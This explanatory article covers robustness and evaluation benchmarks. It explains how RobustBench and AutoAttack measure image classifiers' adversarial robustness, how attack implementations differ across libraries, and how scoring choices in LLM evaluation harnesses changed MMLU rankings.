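1. Auto-PGD follows the model's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. It takes repeated steps that raise the error, and halves the step size when progress stalls.
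2. A second version of Auto-PGD does the same with a different measure of error.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
4. Square Attack ignores the gradient and makes random changes, with up to 5,000 queries to the model for each picture.

The project's README, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, shows a trial of the first two attacks on 50 pictures. The model classified 46 correctly. The first attack made it misclassify 19 of those and the second one more, which left 26 of the 50 pictures (52%) still classified correctly.

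The second measure of error matters because a model can have a useless gradient without being any safer. Suppose a model gives the correct class a score of 10, the runner-up 8 and the third class 4. The usual measure, cross-entropy, turns these scores into probabilities, and the correct class gets 88%. If the developer multiplies every score by 1,000, the model's answers stay exactly the same, but the probability rounds to 100% and the gradient rounds to zero. The attack then has nothing to follow. The alternative measure divides the correct class's lead over the runner-up by the gap between first and third place, and puts a minus sign in front:

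−(10 − 8)/(10 − 4) = −0.33.

Multiplying the scores by 1,000 leaves this number unchanged. (AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at particular wrong classes.)

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers without tuning it for any model. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models.

The code for testing a new model is short:

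```python
clean_acc, robust_acc = benchmark(model, dataset='cifar10', threat_model='Linf')
```

The user names a model, a dataset and a type of change, and RobustBench supplies the limit and the attacks, which makes it fairly simple to compare studies. A 2025 copy of the model table lists 59.53% for a model from a 2019 paper and 73.71% for one from a 2024 paper. Both models faced the same limit on the same dataset, so the 14-point gap is a fair measure of progress on this test.

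### Which models can enter

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients, so Croce and colleagues exclude models that tend to defeat such attacks without being much more robust:

- models whose gradient is zero, for example because they round their input
- models that answer partly at random
- models that solve an optimization problem for each picture before answering

Randomness also makes robust accuracy harder to define, because a model can give different answers for the same image on different runs. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

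Entrants need a public paper and must share the trained model with the RobustBench team, which then reruns the test. The model need not be public. Entrants who temporarily withhold it can run AutoAttack themselves, but the team labels their scores unverified and may remove them later. A Robustness Report, by contrast, can print any table of scores a user supplies.

Central scoring also lets the maintainers correct a mistake for everyone at once. In May 2022 they found that their code had been resizing images unnecessarily in one ImageNet test, and the fix changed the order of the top two models. If each team had scored its own model, some would probably have resized the images and others wouldn't.

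### What the ranking leaves out

Of the 127 entries in 2021, 63 were on a single leaderboard for small pixel changes to CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Another 26 were on leaderboards for "common corruptions" such as fog and blur, which don't involve an attacker.

A model that resists adversarial attacks won't necessarily handle corrupted images well. In the RobustBench README's example of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures under heavy artificial fog, an ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while three models trained to resist attacks managed 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. The main leaderboard would be a poor guide to choosing a model for an outdoor camera. According to the same README, training against attacks does help on average across all the corruptions, so fog is an unfavorable example for such training. Croce and colleagues also warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in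 real use.

The other drawback is that a fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses in a particular model. One entry, from Xiao and colleagues, had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, which lowered it to 7.40%. They had noticed that Square Attack did much better than the attacks that use the gradient, which is suspicious because Square Attack uses less information. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points.

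The warning doesn't fix the score, so the team invites outsiders to attack the listed models with methods designed for each one. The leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy that anyone has found. A model's score can therefore fall years after publication even though the model hasn't changed, so a paper that quotes it should give the date.

A later test shows why outside attacks are still useful. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), a stronger version of AutoAttack barely lowered the accuracy of most defenses, but the SODEF defense lost about another 9%.

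*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the reference benchmark and AutoAttack as its standard tool, although development has been slow. As of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the last code change as March 2025.

### The same attack in different libraries

Several software libraries have their own versions of the same attack, so agreeing on its name isn't enough. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image models. It allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both predictions and gradient calculations.

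Their measure, which they call optimality, rewards attacks that fool the model with small changes. For each picture, they find the smallest change with which any of the attacks succeeded. They then plot the model's accuracy against the size of the allowed change, once for the attack under test and once for this best combination. If *A* and *A*\* are the areas under the two curves, and *R* is the area that would result if no attack ever worked, the score is

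(*R* − *A*) / (*R* − *A*\*).

With invented areas of *R* = 9, *A*\* = 3 and *A* = 5, the attack scores 4/6, or 67%. An attack that matches the best combination scores 100%.

The results for Auto-PGD, which supplies two of AutoAttack's four attacks, varied widely:

| Dataset | How the limit measures change | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Sum of all changes | Original code, 90.9% | ART library, 26% |
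| CIFAR-10 | Largest single change | Original code, 97.5% | ART library, 77.5% |
| ImageNet | Largest single change | AdvLib library, 97% | Original code, 39.1% |
| ImageNet | Straight-line distance | AdvLib library, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% |

Cinà and colleagues traced the gap in the first row to one setting. The original starts once, while ART's version starts from five random points, so it runs out of passes before it has tried small changes. ART's version eventually fooled the models on 98.8% of pictures, but with larger changes than necessary, so the 26% doesn't mean that it missed three-quarters of the weaknesses. In the ImageNet rows, the original code used cross-entropy, while AdvLib used the alternative measure from AutoAttack.

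Neither difference produces an error message. Cinà and colleagues also found several bugs that crash an attack, but a crash is easy to notice.

These results are less worrying for RobustBench than for a team that tests its own defense with whichever library is handy. RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard limits the largest single change, and in that setting the original code came close to the best combination. AutoAttack also runs Auto-PGD with both measures of error, so a poor choice of one does less damage. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues advise practitioners to audit an attack's code before relying on it. In the conference version, also from 2025, Cinà, Rony and colleagues recommend testing new defenses against attacks other than the usual ones.

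### Three ways to mark one exam

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, were similarly surprised to find that Meta's LLaMA model scored far lower on MMLU there than in its own paper. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, covering 57 subjects from law to elementary mathematics. The leaderboard ran it using the LM Evaluation Harness, a program from the research group EleutherAI.

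Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that all claimed to run MMLU: the original code by the test's creators, EleutherAI's harness, and HELM, a harness from Stanford. Their prompts differed slightly. One left out the line naming the subject, for example, and two put "Question:" before the question. The scoring differed more:

- The original code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest as its answer.
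- HELM took whatever the model would write next, which could be something other than a letter.
- EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, meaning the letter followed by the text of the option.

A model can get different marks on the same question depending on the scoring method. Suppose the right answer is B, and the model gives a 35% probability to starting its answer with "The", 30% to "B" and 20% to "A". It gives the text of option B a 5% probability after "B", and the text of option A a 10% probability after "A". Options C and D are unlikely under every method.

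| Program | What it compares | Model's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | B 30%, A 20% | B | Right |
| HELM | "The" 35%, B 30%, A 20% | "The" | Wrong |
| EleutherAI's harness | B 30% × 5% = 1.5%, A 20% × 10% = 2% | A | Wrong |

On the real test, Hugging Face got these scores:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
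| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by 7.8 points under the original code and lost to it by 3.9 under EleutherAI's harness. The ranking depended on the scoring method even though the models answered the same questions, which is normally the safest kind of comparison. The method that lowered the strongest model's score raised the weakest model's, so adding a constant to every score wouldn't have corrected the ranking.

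Volunteers then changed EleutherAI's harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning its leaderboard. "MMLU on EleutherAI's harness" can therefore mean either of two tests, depending on the version. Hugging Face published the exact version of each program, so readers can tell them apart.

### What harnesses fix in 2026

Current harnesses settle many of these choices for their users. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) uses the same simple prompts for every model and publishes every prompt and prediction, so readers can rescore the answers. NVIDIA records more of the setup. It publishes the prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules with its recent Nemotron models. *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluation* (Chlebus, 2026) describes its NeMo Evaluator, which runs its own benchmarks and those of other harnesses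 through one interface. The evaluator records software versions and a fingerprint of the settings. It also gives confidence intervals, which Robustness Gym's standard report lacked.

Using the same prompt and scoring isn't always enough to make results reproducible. Chlebus describes a test that ran as a series of time-limited jobs on a computer cluster. When a job ran out of time, the next one retried the unfinished questions. Slow questions therefore got two or three attempts while fast ones got one, and two runs of the same model produced different scores.

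For AI agents, which use tools over many steps, the software around the model also matters. This software is also called a harness, but in a different sense. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard setup and 55.4% inside Claude Code.

Different harnesses still store their results in incompatible formats. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose a shared one. Each run becomes a JSON file, structured text that programs can read, which records who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores and what they mean. An optional second file holds each question with the model's answer. The team wrote converters for HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect AI, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute.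 Their public database covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results from 31 formats.

The database can store a setting only if the original testers reported it. On average across the 31 formats, 96% of results included the benchmark's source, but only 23% included the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Batzner and colleagues keep incomplete records and mark the gaps. They also keep conflicting records, including both of LLaMA's MMLU scores, so readers can see how the records differ and why.

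They used the format to check HELM's published results by rerunning three models on 14 of its benchmarks. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores matched. On a test that asks whether two product listings describe the same item, the two runs had no examples in common, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows before HELM picked its sample. The sampling procedure was the same both times, and storing the examples would have prevented the problem.

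*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) describes a similar check, with 14 HELM benchmarks in a new program. The rank correlation with HELM's scores averaged 0.74 for the ten benchmarks kept in the study and 0.25 for the four excluded ones, where models often failed to answer in the required format. Only three models were available for the comparison, so a single swap in the ranking changes a benchmark's correlation a lot.

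### Altered inputs and the four choices

Harnesses mostly rerun existing benchmarks, which doesn't by itself test robustness. HELM's first version, in 2022, also scored models on prompts with small changes such as misspellings. Chlebus covers repeated runs, significance tests and checks for leaked test questions, but not altered inputs. A NeMo Evaluator user could test altered inputs by registering an edited copy of a dataset as a new benchmark. If they also saved every answer in the format Batzner and colleagues propose, another team could count how often an edit changed the answer.

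The projects differ most in who makes the choices that a second team would have to copy:

| | Robustness Gym | RobustBench | Language-model harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | The tester, unless they run a Standard Report | The RobustBench team, from public image datasets | The benchmark's authors, though the harness may take a sample |
| Metric | The task in a TestBench, or the tester in a DevBench | The RobustBench team | The harness's developers, and it can change between versions |
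| Attack | The tester, usually from TextAttack's recipes | The RobustBench team, plus outsiders with stronger attacks | None in an ordinary benchmark run |
| Place for results | The tester's own paper, model card or GitHub page | One public leaderboard for each dataset and type of change | Separate leaderboards and papers, with a shared database since 2026 |

The Standard Report was the part of Robustness Gym most like RobustBench, but users had nowhere to submit their reports, and no team reran their models to check the results.
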